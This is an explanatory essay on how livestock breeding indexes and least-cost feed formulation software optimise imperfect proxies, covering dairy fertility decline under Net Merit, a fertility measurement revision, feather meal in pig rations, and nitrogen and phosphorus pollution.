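A breeder who ranks animals on several traits has to decide what each trait is worth. The breeder also has to estimate each animal's genetic merit from records that partly reflect feed, weather and luck. Selection index theory, which the geneticist L. N. Hazel set out in 1943, handles the second task once the breeder has done the first. The best weights to put on the records are

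b = P⁻¹Ga

- a is the list of economic values, meaning what one unit of genetic improvement in each trait is worth.
- G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. It describes how much genes make each trait vary and how far the traits move together.
- P is the same kind of table for the records themselves, including everything that isn't genetic. Multiplying by its inverse, P⁻¹, discounts noisy records and avoids double counting when two records carry the same information.
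- b is the resulting list of weights. The breeder multiplies each animal's records by these weights and adds up the results.

Only the weights in a represent what the breeder wants. A trait with a weight of zero is omitted from the breeding objective, and its genetic correlations with the other traits determine whether it rises or falls.

Suppose a breeder has one milk record and one fertility record for each cow, both measured in standard deviations. Milk has a heritability of 0.25, fertility has a heritability of 0.04, the genetic correlation between them is −0.4, and the records themselves are uncorrelated. P then has no effect, and G contains variances of 0.25 and 0.04 and a covariance of −0.04. If a unit of milk is worth 1 and a unit of fertility is worth w, the weights are

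b(milk) = 0.25 − 0.04w  
b(fertility) = −0.04 + 0.04w

The table gives the change in each trait per generation, in standard deviations, at a selection intensity of 1. The last two columns show what would happen if the breeder knew every cow's genetic merit exactly.

| w | Milk, one record | Fertility, one record | Milk, merit known | Fertility, merit known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.50 | −0.08 |
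| 1 | +0.25 | −0.04 | +0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.23 | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.08 |
| 3.6 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 5 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.17 |

At w = 0, where the breeder cares only about milk, the fertility record gets a negative weight. The breeder would choose the less fertile of two cows with equal yields, because poor fertility is weak evidence of good genes for milk. At w = 1 the fertility record gets no weight, and fertility keeps falling.

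With one record per cow, fertility holds steady only at a w of about 3.6, which reduces progress in milk yield by 41%. With exact knowledge of genetic merit, a w of 1 is enough and the reduction is 8%. How much progress breeders give up to protect fertility therefore depends heavily on how well they can measure it. A single cow's fertility record is mostly noise, so geneticists pool the records of many daughters of each bull.

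The main American index today is Lifetime Net Merit, an estimate of the extra lifetime profit that an animal passes on to each daughter. USDA (2025) writes it as NM$ = a′u, where a lists the dollar value of each trait and u lists the animal's *predicted transmitting abilities* (PTAs). Each PTA estimates how far the animal's daughters will differ from the average in one trait. The PTAs already allow for heritability and noise, so the index just multiplies each one by its dollar value and adds the results.

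USDA gives the example of a bull worth $1,171. His daughters should give 114 more pounds of fat than average, which adds $571 at $5.01 a pound. *Daughter pregnancy rate* (DPR), the percentage of non-pregnant cows expected to become pregnant in each 21-day period, is worth $6 per point. If the bull's DPR were three points lower, a very large difference, he would lose $18 directly, and four extra pounds of fat would more than offset that loss. He would probably lose more indirectly, because cows that are slow to conceive tend to leave the herd early and the index values each month of a cow's productive life at $30.

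### What the American index has counted since 1971

The 1971 index included only milk and fat, and USDA soon added protein. Net Merit replaced this approach in 1994, subtracting feed costs and adding productive life (how long a cow stays in the milking herd) and a measure of udder health. USDA added daughter pregnancy rate (DPR) in 2003. The table groups the traits in USDA's history of the index and gives each group's share of the total, ignoring whether the weights are positive or negative.

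| Share of the index (%) | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100 | 74 | 55 | 35 | 39 |
| Productive life | 0 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
| Fertility | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Udder health, disease and survival | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Smaller cows that eat less | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| Shape of udder, feet and legs | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Ease of calving | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

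These shares depend on how much the cows' true genetic merit varies. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the national evaluations, announced percentages for April 2025 that depend instead on how much the predictions vary, so traits that are hard to predict get less weight. Its shares are 31.8% for fat, 13% each for protein and productive life, −11% for body weight, −6.8% for feed intake beyond what a cow's size and yield explain, and 5.9% for cow survival. The share for DPR fell from 4.1% to 2.1%, while the share for cow conception rate, the chance of pregnancy at each insemination, rose from 1.0% to 1.8%.

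The weights also depend on price forecasts, since a bull chosen today affects milk sales years later. The 2021 index was based on a forecast butterfat price of $2.10 a pound, but the actual price averaged $2.88 over the next few years. The 2025 revision therefore moved weight from protein to fat.

Scandinavian breeders had included fertility decades earlier. Norway has had it in its national index since 1972, according to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, and Sweden's index covered twelve traits by 1975. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, explains that health and fitness received less attention because breeders had no accurate evaluations of traits with low heritability. He thinks including fertility in an index, even with poor data, might have reduced or prevented the decline in fertility. The Scandinavian indexes suggest that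 American breeders could have tried this much sooner.

### Fertility falls as yield rises

Estimated genetic merit for milk rose by about 2,600 kg between American Holstein cows born in 1971 and those born in 2002. Over the same period, estimated genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell every year, by about six percentage points in total. Norman, Wright and Miller report these figures in *Response to alternative genetic-economic indices for Holsteins across 2 generations*, where they also tested how much the choice of index mattered.

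They ranked more than 100,000 bulls on each of four past indexes. They then compared cows whose sires and maternal grandsires ranked high on an index with cows whose sires and maternal grandsires ranked low. The data covered 1.76 million cows for most traits, and the comparison adjusted for herd and year of birth. The table shows how the high-ranked group differed from the low-ranked one.

| Index | Milk | Productive life | Pregnancy rate | Stillbirths |
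|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (milk, fat) | +1,366 kg | +2.2 months | −1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| 1977 (adds protein) | +1,127 kg | +2.1 months | −1.4 points | −0.9 points |
| 1994 (adds productive life, udder health) | +755 kg | +5.8 months | +0.1 points | −2.3 points |
| 2006 (adds fertility, calving and body shape) | +219 kg | +6.3 months | +1.2 points | −4.6 points |

Pregnancy rate fell, held steady and then rose, as in the two-trait example. It held steady under the 1994 index, even though that index didn't include fertility, because the index rewarded longevity and fertile cows stay in the herd longer. Selecting for a correlated trait can therefore protect an omitted one for a while. The differences are probably exaggerated, since the bulls' ratings are based partly on records from these same cows.

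Fertility also declined on Irish farms. Cummins, Lonergan and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of genetic merit for fertility traits on production characteristics*, cite a study of 14 spring-calving herds in which the share of cows that calved from their first insemination fell from 55% in 1990 to 44% in 2001. Over the same period, the share of Holstein genes in the herds rose from 8% to 63% as farmers bred for more milk. Poor fertility is a serious problem in Ireland because farms time calving to match the growth of grass, and a cow that conceives late misses the season. Ireland introduced a broader breeding index in 2001 and later gave fertility and survival about 35% of the weight, nearly as much as milk production.

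Cummins and colleagues then tested whether high yield and good fertility can go together. They bought heifers with similar genetic merit for milk but either good or poor genetic merit for fertility, and managed them as one herd. The fertile group conceived 86 days after calving on average, compared with 114 days for the other group, and needed 1.8 inseminations per cow instead of 2.8. The fertile group also gave slightly more milk, 19.5 kg a day compared with 18.7 kg, with no detectable difference in feed intake. The fertility results come from one breeding season and only a few dozen cows, but national records from several thousand cows showed the same pattern. The negative genetic correlation between milk and fertility holds on average, but breeders who measure both can find animals that are good at both.

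### Yield and fertility improve together

The fertility of American dairy cows stopped falling in the early 2000s, while milk yield continued to rise. A geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, writing in the farming magazine Ag Proud, dates the turning point to 2000 and credits the decision to add productive life, and then daughter pregnancy rate, to the index. Between 2010 and 2020, the average number of inseminations per conception in recorded Holstein herds fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

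Breeding can't explain all of this. Norman and colleagues estimate that genetic merit for pregnancy rate was still falling in cows born in 2002, which did not calve until about 2004. If pregnancy rates on farms began to recover around 2000, better management probably came first. Ag Proud also credits changes in breeding routines, feed and housing. Farmers didn't follow the index closely either. VanRaden notes that many breeders were slow to use new traits. Judging contests had taught breeders to admire big cows, and according to VanRaden, cows kept getting bigger in the 1990s although larger cows were less profitable at a given yield.

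The best evidence on how long a repair takes comes from Morton (2023), *Temporal trends in estimated breeding values for daughter fertility*, which analysed 33 million Australian calvings from 1980 to 2022. Australia added fertility to its national index in 2004, but the average fertility rating of Holstein bulls kept falling for bulls born up to 2009. The average for cows began to rise with those born from 2013. Across all calving cows, the average fell from 111 in 1980 to a low of 102 in 2013, then rose to 105 by 2022. Herds had therefore regained only a third of the loss 18 years after the index changed.

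Herds lag behind bulls for several reasons. A bull born in the year of a change has no milking daughters for several years, and the herd still contains cows bred before the change. A few bulls father a large share of all cows, so the average bull can improve before the average cow does. Farmers also choose different bulls. Many Australian cows born in 2020 still had sires with below-average fertility ratings, and in 2021 herd averages ranged from 98 to 111. Farmers tended to keep the more fertile cows, but Morton found this effect minimal compared with the decline among bulls.

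Morton estimates that the genetic decline in fertility cut the share of cows pregnant by week six of the breeding season by 13 to 16 percentage points between 1980 and 2013. Among Holsteins that calved as two-year-olds, 61% of those born in 1980 were still in the herd at age six, compared with 39% of those born in 2015. Other changes in farming may have contributed to this drop, but Morton considers the loss of fertility a major cause.

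### Traits the current index may still let slide

CDCB's *Introducing Net Merit 2025* (2025) advises farmers to check whether each trait they care about is expected to move in the right direction, rather than focus on the index's individual weights. USDA publishes forecasts of these changes, and most are favourable. Selecting on the 2025 index should raise milk yield, longevity, survival and resistance to the six diseases it covers.

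The feet and legs score is the clearest exception. Its weight is positive but only 0.4% of the total, and USDA expects the score to fall by 0.33 units per decade, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The effect on lameness is uncertain, because the score describes the shape of the feet and legs, and lameness is not one of the six diseases. Selecting for productive life probably gives some protection, since farmers cull lame cows, but a lame cow still counts as a success under that trait for as long as she stays in the herd.

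USDA also expected DPR to fall slightly, by 0.2 points per decade, despite its positive weight. The version of the index for grazing herds gives fertility a higher value because those herds need cows to calve at the same time each year. DPR has 5.6% of the weight in that version instead of 2.1%, and its expected change turns positive, the same reversal as in the two-trait example.

Animal welfare enters these calculations only when it affects farm income. USDA acknowledges that welfare may be a goal of society but gives it no monetary value in Net Merit. A disease that costs the farmer little to treat therefore gets little weight, even if it is painful.

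### How the fertility measure drifted

In the same report, DPR was expected to fall even though cow conception rate, which depends on many of the same genes, was expected to rise by 2.2 points per decade. Much of this discrepancy probably came from how geneticists calculated DPR.

After a cow calves, farmers leave a *voluntary waiting period* before trying to breed her again. When geneticists introduced DPR in 2003, they assumed that this period lasted 50 days on every farm, with some leeway up to 70. Suppose two cows each conceive 40 days after their farmers start trying, but one farmer starts on day 50 and the other on day 80. The cows become pregnant 90 and 120 days after calving, and the old calculation would treat most of that 30-day gap as a difference in fertility. By USDA's rule of thumb, four days equal about one point of DPR, so the later start could make the second cow look up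 to seven points worse.

Comparing cows with their herd mates should remove much of the difference between farms. But many farms now use different waiting periods before rebreeding for first-time mothers and older cows, and some decide cow by cow. If farmers wait longest with their best milkers, bulls that sire good milkers will appear to have less fertile daughters than they do.

Farms also increasingly use hormones to synchronise cows' cycles so that they can inseminate them at a set time without watching for signs of heat. *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* (Peñagaricano, Schlesser and Sterry) describes early findings that bulls rank differently when their fertility data come from timed inseminations rather than observed heat. Many farmers breed some of their cows to beef bulls. In 2024, 28.9% of recorded cow inseminations used Angus bulls and 43.0% used Holstein bulls, according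 to *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles* (McWhorter, 2025). The evaluation didn't account for the breed of the bull used at each insemination.

Young bulls' ratings had a separate flaw, because their most fertile daughters entered the data first. McWhorter illustrates this with two heifers born in the same month. The more fertile one calves in April 2024 and conceives again in July, and her pregnancy is confirmed by August, in time for the December evaluation. The other needs more inseminations each time and conceives in October, too late for her pregnancy to be confirmed before the November cutoff. Their father's December rating therefore includes only the more fertile daughter. As less fertile daughters entered the data, many young bulls' ratings fell from one evaluation to the next.

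The proxy failed without anyone gaming the metric. Farmers changed their waiting periods and the semen they used for their own reasons, and the old assumption gradually stopped fitting the data. CDCB began a review in 2024, after it noticed seasonal swings, falling ratings for young bulls and genetic trends moving in unexpected directions.

The new calculation took effect in August 2026. For each herd and year, it sets the waiting period at the point when a fifth of the cows have had their first insemination, with separate values for first-time mothers and older cows. A daughter's record counts only once she is 36 months old, which gives slower daughters time to enter the data. The revised conception rates account for the breed of the service bull. CDCB also introduced a trait called *first service to conception*, which counts the days from a cow's first insemination to her pregnancy, so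 it doesn't depend on when the farmer starts inseminating her.

The effects on fertility ratings were large. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average DPR of Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 points between the April and August evaluations. CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports that the genetic trend, which had looked flat or falling, now rises, and attributes this to better measurement rather than a sudden change in the cows. Correlations between bulls' old and new DPR rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 across groups of bulls.

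The revision makes the exact size of the earlier American decline less certain, but the evidence for the decline doesn't come from DPR alone. The Irish figures count calvings from first inseminations, so an assumed 50-day wait cannot distort them in the same way.

Rankings on Net Merit hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. Fertility has so little weight that a serious error in measuring it barely affects the total, so breeders who watched only Net Merit would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The small weight limited the damage from the error, but it also limits how much the index can improve fertility, even with the better measure. CDCB did not change the index formula in August, as Dairy Herd Management's *The New Math of Merit* (2026) explains, so the new DPR has the weight that USDA calculated for the old one.

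Fixing one measure also upset others. Ratings for productive life fell on average because the calculation uses several correlated traits to predict longevity, even though better fertility ratings might have been expected to raise them. CDCB now hopes to base productive life on direct records alone. In the same evaluation, one bull received an implausible rating of 22% for a new trait, calves' resistance to respiratory disease. CDCB cites this as a reason not to add new traits to an index immediately.

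### Genomic selection speeds up gains and errors

Breeders once had to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before they knew much about his genes. Genomic selection removes most of that wait by using a statistical model to predict a calf's merit from his DNA markers and the records of other animals. By March 2024 the American database held genotypes for more than 7 million Holsteins, according to *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices*.

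Breeders can now choose parents at a younger age and more accurately. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* estimates that this has raised the rate of genetic improvement in dairy cattle by 50–100% for most traits, and by more for some traits with low heritability. Fertility is one of the traits that stood to gain most. Peñagaricano and colleagues report that genomics makes fertility predictions 47% to 52% more reliable than predictions from the parents' average. In the two-trait example, this moves breeders from the columns of the table with larger losses towards those with smaller losses.

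Mistakes spread just as quickly. A young bull with no daughters is rated only on the model's prediction, so any bias in the DPR calculation also biases his rating. He may father thousands of calves before his daughters' records can correct it. In August 2026, these young bulls changed rank more than older bulls with many daughters.

Faster selection can also make the index out of date. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can keep a proxy safe by revising it, provided the optimiser moves slowly compared with the revisions. USDA updates Net Merit every few years, which was frequent when each generation of bulls took many years to test. The genetic correlations behind an index can now change between updates, as Misztal and Lourenco reported for pigs.

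The geneticist Douglas Falconer described one likely reason in 1960. Selection on several traits first makes gene variants that help all of them common. Most of the remaining variation then comes from variants that help one trait and harm another, which strengthens the remaining conflict between the traits. This is a reason for geneticists to re-estimate G regularly, although it hasn't stopped dairy fertility from recovering, and the pig findings may not apply to cattle.

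Inbreeding is another drawback of faster selection. When breeders everywhere use the same ranking, they tend to choose related bulls, and later generations of cattle become more closely related. Peñagaricano and colleagues write that inbreeding in dairy cattle is increasing faster than in the past and that its long-term effect on fertility needs more attention. In a simulation of 50 generations, *The long-term effects of genomic selection* found that genomic selection used up genetic variation much faster than selection on the animals' own records, and slightly faster than selection using pedigrees. Progress slowed as the variation ran out.

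Net Merit has no separate entry for inbreeding. USDA recommends that farmers also use mating software that avoids pairing close relatives, but notes that the gains from this software, unlike those from selection, don't build up over generations. Farmers using the software can choose only among the bulls on offer, which breeding companies select largely for their index scores.

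## Software that finds the cheapest feed

A feed mill can change what animals eat within a week, while breeding takes generations to change the animals themselves. Pomar and Remus (2019), in *Precision pig feeding*, put feed at 60–70% of the cost of producing pigs, poultry or cattle, so even small savings per tonne matter. Since the 1950s, mills have used linear programming to find the cheapest mix that meets a list of nutritional limits, and *Big Data and AI‐Powered Modeling* (2025) still ranks it as the most widely used method.

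Ration software treats the animal's needs as constraints, whereas a dairy index gives fertility a weight. Constraints protect needs more strongly than weights do, but they cover only the needs included in the software.

### Why the cheapest ration sits on its limits

McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Linear Programming Modeling*, set out the problem like this:

minimise Σ c_j F_j  
subject to LL_i ≤ Σ a_ij F_j ≤ UL_i for every nutrient i, with Σ F_j = 1 and F_j ≥ 0

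- F_j is the share of ingredient j in the ration, and c_j is its price.
- a_ij is the amount of nutrient i in a unit of ingredient j.
- LL_i and UL_i are the lowest and highest amounts of nutrient i that the nutritionist will accept.

Cost and nutrients scale with the amount of each ingredient, so twice as much maize costs twice as much and supplies twice the protein. If a mix meets every limit with something to spare, replacing a little of an expensive ingredient with a cheaper one saves money. Each further kilogram replaced saves the same amount, so the swap is worth continuing until the mix reaches a limit. At the cheapest ration, every swap that would save money breaks a limit, and the number of limits met exactly normally equals the number of ingredients in the mix.

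IBM's *Linear Programming-Feed Manufacturing*, a manual from the 1960s, gives a realistic example of a broiler feed with 18 possible ingredients. The cheapest formula uses 12 of them and exactly meets 12 limits, counting the total weight as one. A week later, the price of soybean meal (what remains after soybeans are crushed for oil) had dropped from $84 to $75 a ton. Its share of the new formula rose from 16.8% to 22.4%, corn gluten meal and meat scraps dropped out, and crab meal came in. In the first week, a price rise of 22 cents a ton would have removed the meat scraps.

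Jumps can be much larger when there are fewer limits. In McCarl and Spreen's example of a cattle ration, potato slurry is available at one cent a kilogram. The cheapest ration is 95.6% slurry, and it stays the cheapest until slurry costs about 11 cents. Above 13 cents, the ration contains no slurry. The model uses only prices and nutrients, so whether cattle would eat that much slurry doesn't affect the result.

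Mills deal with this by capping individual ingredients. IBM's broiler feed, for example, could contain no more than 15% barley and milo (a type of sorghum). According to the manual, nobody had good measurements of palatability, smell or texture, so formulators limited the ingredients instead. Some also set minimum amounts of fish meal or whey, in case these contained unidentified growth factors. These limits are crude, but they are a sensible way to protect something that a formulator cannot yet measure.

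### What a limit costs

A limit's *shadow price* is how much the cost of the cheapest ration would rise if the limit were one unit stricter. The software calculates it along with the recipe. In IBM's first week, one more percentage point of protein would have cost 22 cents a ton, and one more point of fat 87 cents. Raising the minimum for methionine and cystine, two sulphur-containing amino acids, would have cost far more, about $2.07 for each extra tenth of a point. Glycine, another amino acid, had a shadow price of zero because the formula already contained more than the minimum.

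Shadow prices hold only for small changes, and they vary with market prices. The shadow price of lysine fell from 58 cents a point to zero in the second week, when the formula's extra soybean meal supplied more lysine than the limit required.

Nutritionists can use these shadow prices to see which requirements are expensive and check whether the animals need them. But a variable left out of the model has no shadow price, so if a cheaper ration makes manure more polluting, the printout shows the saving but not the pollution.

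### Meeting a protein limit with feathers

Suppose a pig feed must contain at least 20% crude protein. Maize has 8% protein and costs €200 a tonne, and soybean meal has 46% and costs €400. If s is the share of soybean meal, then 8 + 38s = 20, so s is 31.6% and the feed costs about €263 a tonne.

Feather meal, made by pressure-cooking feathers from poultry slaughter, contains 80% protein and costs €300 a tonne. If the mill can buy it, the programme drops the soybean meal and uses 16.7% feather meal, and the feed costs €217 a tonne. The feed still contains 20% protein, but it has less than half as much lysine as before. Lysine is the amino acid that usually runs short first when pigs eat cereals.

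The table shows what happens as the nutritionist changes the limits. The two lysine limits are alternatives, and the 20% protein minimum applies throughout.

| Rule | Maize | Soybean meal | Feather meal | Protein | Total lysine | Digestible lysine | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feather meal | 68.4% | 31.6% | – | 20% | 1.05% | 0.91% | €263 |
| Feather meal allowed | 83.3% | 0 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.45% | 0.28% | €217 |
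| At least 1% total lysine | 46.7% | 0 | 53.3% | 46% | 1.00% | 0.58% | €253 |
| At least 0.85% digestible lysine | 69.8% | 28.7% | 1.5% | 20% | 1.00% | 0.85% | €259 |

The example uses IBM's figure of 0.2% lysine for maize. Its figure of 2.9% for soybean meal is in line with *Nutritional value of soy products fed to pigs*, by Stein, Roth and colleagues, and its figure of 1.7% for feather meal is based on Feedipedia's *Feather meal*.

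The obvious fix, a limit on total lysine, makes the feed stranger. Feather meal contains little lysine for a protein source, but it is so cheap that it still supplies lysine at a lower cost than soybean meal. The programme therefore uses enough of it to reach 1%, which more than doubles the protein. Much of that lysine is no use to the pig. In a University of Illinois trial, pigs could digest only 48–59% of the lysine in four batches of feather meal without added blood, compared with the 88–89% that Stein and colleagues give for soybean meal. A limit on digestible lysine brings the soybean meal back. (The table assumes 56% for feather meal, 88% for soybean meal and 75% for maize.)

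No competent mill would sell a feed that was half feathers. Feedipedia describes an experiment in which pigs grew normally with 8% feather meal in their diet but gained less weight at 10%. The European Union banned feather meal from pig feed after the BSE outbreak, and the ban was still in force in 2020. An ingredient cap or a law would rule out the half-feather feed, but the protein limit alone would allow it.

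Crude protein is a weak proxy because laboratories usually measure nitrogen and multiply it by 6.25, so the figure includes any nitrogen-rich substance, such as the industrial chemical melamine. The shadow prices show how much the protein limit served as a proxy for lysine. An extra point of protein costs €5.26 a tonne in the maize and soybean ration but €0.56 in the last ration, where an extra tenth of a point of digestible lysine costs €7.44.

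Since protein is now almost free, the nutritionist might drop the protein limit altogether. Suppose the mill can also buy pure synthetic lysine at €1,500 a tonne. The cheapest feed is then maize with 0.7% lysine, which costs about €209 a tonne and contains less than 9% protein. It meets the lysine limit but is short of threonine, tryptophan and other amino acids. The protein limit had been a crude proxy for these, so a nutritionist who removes it has to list every nutrient it covered.

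A ration that only just meets its lysine minimum falls short whenever the ingredients contain less lysine than the mill assumed. The programme also tends to pick ingredients whose nutrient content the mill has overestimated, because the error makes them look like better value. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Nutritionists add safety margins to guard against shortfalls, but on most days the animals excrete the surplus.

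### From crude protein to amino acids

American poultry formulators made these changes over several decades. According to *Progress of amino acid nutrition for diet protein reduction in poultry* (2021), they removed the minimum for crude protein, lifted the caps on synthetic amino acids, switched to digestible amino acids and then set each one in proportion to lysine. They made the earlier changes as synthetic amino acids became cheaper and feed costs fell.

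The same changes reduce nitrogen in manure. An animal can build protein only until one essential amino acid runs out. It breaks down the surplus of the others and excretes the nitrogen, which can pollute air and water. Pomar, Andretta and Remus (2021), in *Feeding Strategies to Reduce Nutrient Losses*, simulated this for pigs growing from 25 to 50 kg. They started with a feed without synthetic amino acids and added one until another became the scarcest, keeping digestible lysine constant.

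| Synthetic amino acids | Crude protein | Nitrogen eaten per day | Nitrogen excreted per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 69.7 g | 42.3 g |
| Lysine | 20.9% | 65.2 g | 37.7 g |
| + threonine | 20.1% | 62.7 g | 35.3 g |
| + tryptophan and methionine | 18.6% | 58.2 g | 30.7 g |
| + valine | 16.5% | 51.3 g | 23.9 g |

Nitrogen excretion fell by 44%, and the last feed was 11% cheaper than the first at January 2021 prices. The simulation assumed that pigs grew equally well on all five feeds, but real pigs don't always do so. *The Effect of Dietary Protein Restriction in Phase Feeding Systems* (2025) found a better nitrogen balance on a lower-protein diet with three feeding phases, but cites another experiment in which growing pigs retained 7% less nitrogen when their feed went from 18% to 15% protein, despite four added amino acids. The feed may have been short of another essential amino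 acid.

The climate benefit depends on the ingredients the amino acids replace. Cappelaere, Le Cour Grandmaison and colleagues (2021), in *Amino Acid Supplementation to Reduce Environmental Impacts of Broiler and Pig Production*, find that it depends mainly on the emissions attributed to soybean meal, including those from clearing land. They work for METEX NOOVISTAGO, which makes amino acids for feed, but their finding about soybeans is a reason to be cautious about general claims of climate benefits.

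Nitrogen excretion fell even though it wasn't part of the objective, because protein was expensive and the software stopped including more than the animals could use. If a protein-rich by-product became cheap enough, the same software would add excess protein again, as it did with the feathers. A maximum for crude protein prevents this, and French guidelines set one for pig feed.

### Phosphorus that pigs can't digest

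Around 60–80% of the phosphorus in animal feed is bound in a compound called phytate, according to *The Growth Performance, Nutrient Digestibility, Gut Bacteria and Bone Strength of Broilers* (2022). Pigs and poultry produce too little phytase, the enzyme that breaks phytate down. Mills traditionally added mineral phosphate to meet the animals' needs, and the phytate phosphorus went into the manure. Phosphorus that washes into lakes and rivers can cause algal blooms and kill fish.

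Adding phytase to the feed releases much of this phosphorus. Stein and colleagues report that phytase can raise phosphorus digestibility in soy products from about 48% to more than 60%. In *Effect of Microbial Phytase on Ileal Digestibility of Minerals* (2022), a trial with 432 pigs, higher doses reduced the minerals in dung and urine and increased those in thigh bones.

To get the full benefit, the mill has to credit phytase with the phosphorus it releases. The software then removes mineral phosphate to save money. If the formula still contains the old amount of phosphate, the pigs absorb more phosphorus than they need and excrete the excess in their urine.

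In *Application of energy and nutrient reductions to a mixed-cereal diet* (2025), pig diets with phytase and no added phosphate cost 5.5–7.3% less per kilogram of weight gain. These savings exclude the cost of the enzymes, and only the largest was statistically significant. The carbon footprint was 6.0–6.8% lower in two of the diets. As with amino acids, the cleaner feed was also cheaper because the mill had been buying a nutrient that the animals could get another way.

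### A different ration for every pig

Even a well-formulated feed oversupplies most of the animals that eat it. Pigs in a group grow at different rates, and each pig needs less lysine per kilogram of feed as it gets older. Farms set the feed for the most demanding animals because underfed pigs grow more slowly, while overfed pigs still grow almost as well as they can. Farms typically change the feed only about three times before slaughter.

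Pomar and Remus describe a feeder that mixes a ration for each pig. The feeder reads an electronic ear tag and blends a nutrient-rich feed with one lower in nutrients, in servings of 15 to 25 grams. A model uses the pig's recent weight and feed intake to predict how much it will eat and grow the next day, then calculates how much lysine it needs.

Adjusting the feed every day for the whole group reduced nitrogen excretion by 12% compared with a conventional three-phase programme. Adjusting it for each pig reduced lysine intake by 27% and nitrogen excretion by nearly 30%, with no loss of growth. Pomar and Remus expect feed costs to fall by 1–3% with group feeding and 8–10% with individual feeding. They give a higher figure of nearly 40% for nitrogen and phosphorus in their introduction, and in their conclusion they forecast 60% with better models.

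These savings don't account for the cost of the feeders. *A Simplified Daily Fit Model to Reduce Costs and Nutrient Intake* (2024) cautions that automated feeding may pay off only on some farms. *Daily diet adjustments based on predefined group feeding curves* (2026) proposes a more practical version, which changes the feed daily to follow a curve set in advance for the group.

Individual feeding also relies on a proxy. The model calculates rations as if every pig used amino acids with the same efficiency, but Pomar and Remus point out that pigs differ and can adjust their growth to what they eat. A feeder can therefore deliver exactly the calculated ration and still give a particular pig too much or too little.

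### Putting pollution in the objective

A nutritionist can include pollution in a ration programme in two main ways. One is to give it a weight, so that the software minimises feed cost plus, say, €50 for every tonne of carbon dioxide. The other is to cap emissions and minimise feed cost as before. The cap's shadow price is then the cost of avoiding one more tonne, which can be compared with a carbon tax or the cost of cutting emissions elsewhere.

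Some methane reductions add nothing to the cost of feed. *Can nutritional grouping lower feed costs and enteric methane* (2026) simulated dairy rations using only ingredients that farms already had. Minimising cost alone made the feed 32% cheaper than the original ration, and minimising methane alone cut methane by 12%. Optimising for both produced a ration at the lowest possible cost with 10% less methane than the cost-only ration. Several rations presumably tied, or nearly tied, for cheapest, and the cost-only programme did not take methane into account when selecting one.

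Other reductions cost money. *Total replacement of soybean meal with alternative plant-based ingredients* (2024) compared a standard broiler diet with eight soya-free ones. The soya-free diets cut the carbon footprint, including emissions from land-use change, from 2,136 g of CO₂ per kilogram of weight gain to between 1,043 and 1,111 g. Feed cost rose from €0.584 per kilogram of gain to between €0.607 and €0.658 at June 2021 prices, or €21 to €72 per tonne of CO₂ avoided. The birds also needed slightly more feed to gain the same weight. *ASAS-NANP symposium* (2025) describes a model for pigs in which adding environmental impacts to the feed objective reduced both pollution and the farm's gross margin.

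Reducing the cost of feed therefore also reduces pollution when the mill is paying for nutrients that the animals excrete. The two goals conflict when cleaner ingredients cost more, or when cutting nutrients further would slow growth. Pomar and colleagues estimate that feeding pigs 90% of the lysine they need would cut nitrogen excretion by nearly 20% but reduce the protein they put on by about 5%.

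A ration that looks better per tonne can also be worse per pig, because pigs eat more of a feed that is low in energy. Cost per tonne is therefore a flawed proxy. *Economic and environmental assessments of combined genetics and nutrition optimization strategies* (2021) avoids this by minimising the price per unit of usable energy. Emissions per tonne of feed have the same flaw. When *Substituting maize and soybean meal with non-conventional feed ingredients* (2026) modelled changes to Chinese pig diets, emissions did not always fall, and the footprint was more sensitive to how efficiently pigs converted feed into weight than to any other factor tested.

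Feed companies have begun to use these methods, which *Sustainable swine feeding programs require the convergence of multiple dimensions* (2022) describes as an emerging approach in the pork industry. Pomar and colleagues see the main obstacle as deciding who pays. The best ration for society may not be best for the farmer, so they argue that governments would need policies to share the cost between consumers and the industry.

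## Milking robots, automatic feeders and barn controllers

A farmer can overrule a ration recipe before any animal eats the feed, but milking robots, feeding stations and ventilation controllers act before the farmer sees the results, often many times an hour. *Precision livestock farming* (Norton, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists three things such a system needs: sensors that measure the animal continuously, a reliable prediction of how the animal will respond, and an algorithm that combines the two. The list doesn't include a goal, which the farmer or the manufacturer supplies separately as a minimum time between milkings, a margin over feed cost or a target weight.

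### Admitting or refusing a cow

In most robot herds, nobody brings the cows in for milking at fixed times. A cow walks to the robot by herself, largely because it gives her concentrate (a rich feed based on grain and by-products) while it milks her. A visit goes like this:

1. A reader identifies the cow from a transponder, often on her collar. Birk (2002), in *Automatic milking apparatus*, a patent assigned to the equipment maker DeLaval, describes a control unit that then accepts or rejects her.
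2. The software checks how long ago the robot last milked her and, on some settings, how much milk to expect. A cow that gives 40 kg a day makes about 1.7 kg an hour, so after six hours the robot can expect 10 kg.
3. If it is too soon, the robot lets her out without milking or feeding her. Otherwise it attaches the teat cups and dispenses her concentrate.
4. The software records her yield, the time she took and the feed she received, and uses these records to update her settings.

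Farms set these rules differently. On the farm in *Relationship Between Subclinical Mastitis Occurrence and Pathogen Prevalence*, a cow's access depended on how long ago she had calved and how far into her next pregnancy she was. *Feed cost efficiency in robotic milking systems* (Andelieri, Vilanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian farm that gave cows 1 kg of concentrate for every 7 litres of milk, or about 5.7 kg a day for a cow producing 40 litres.

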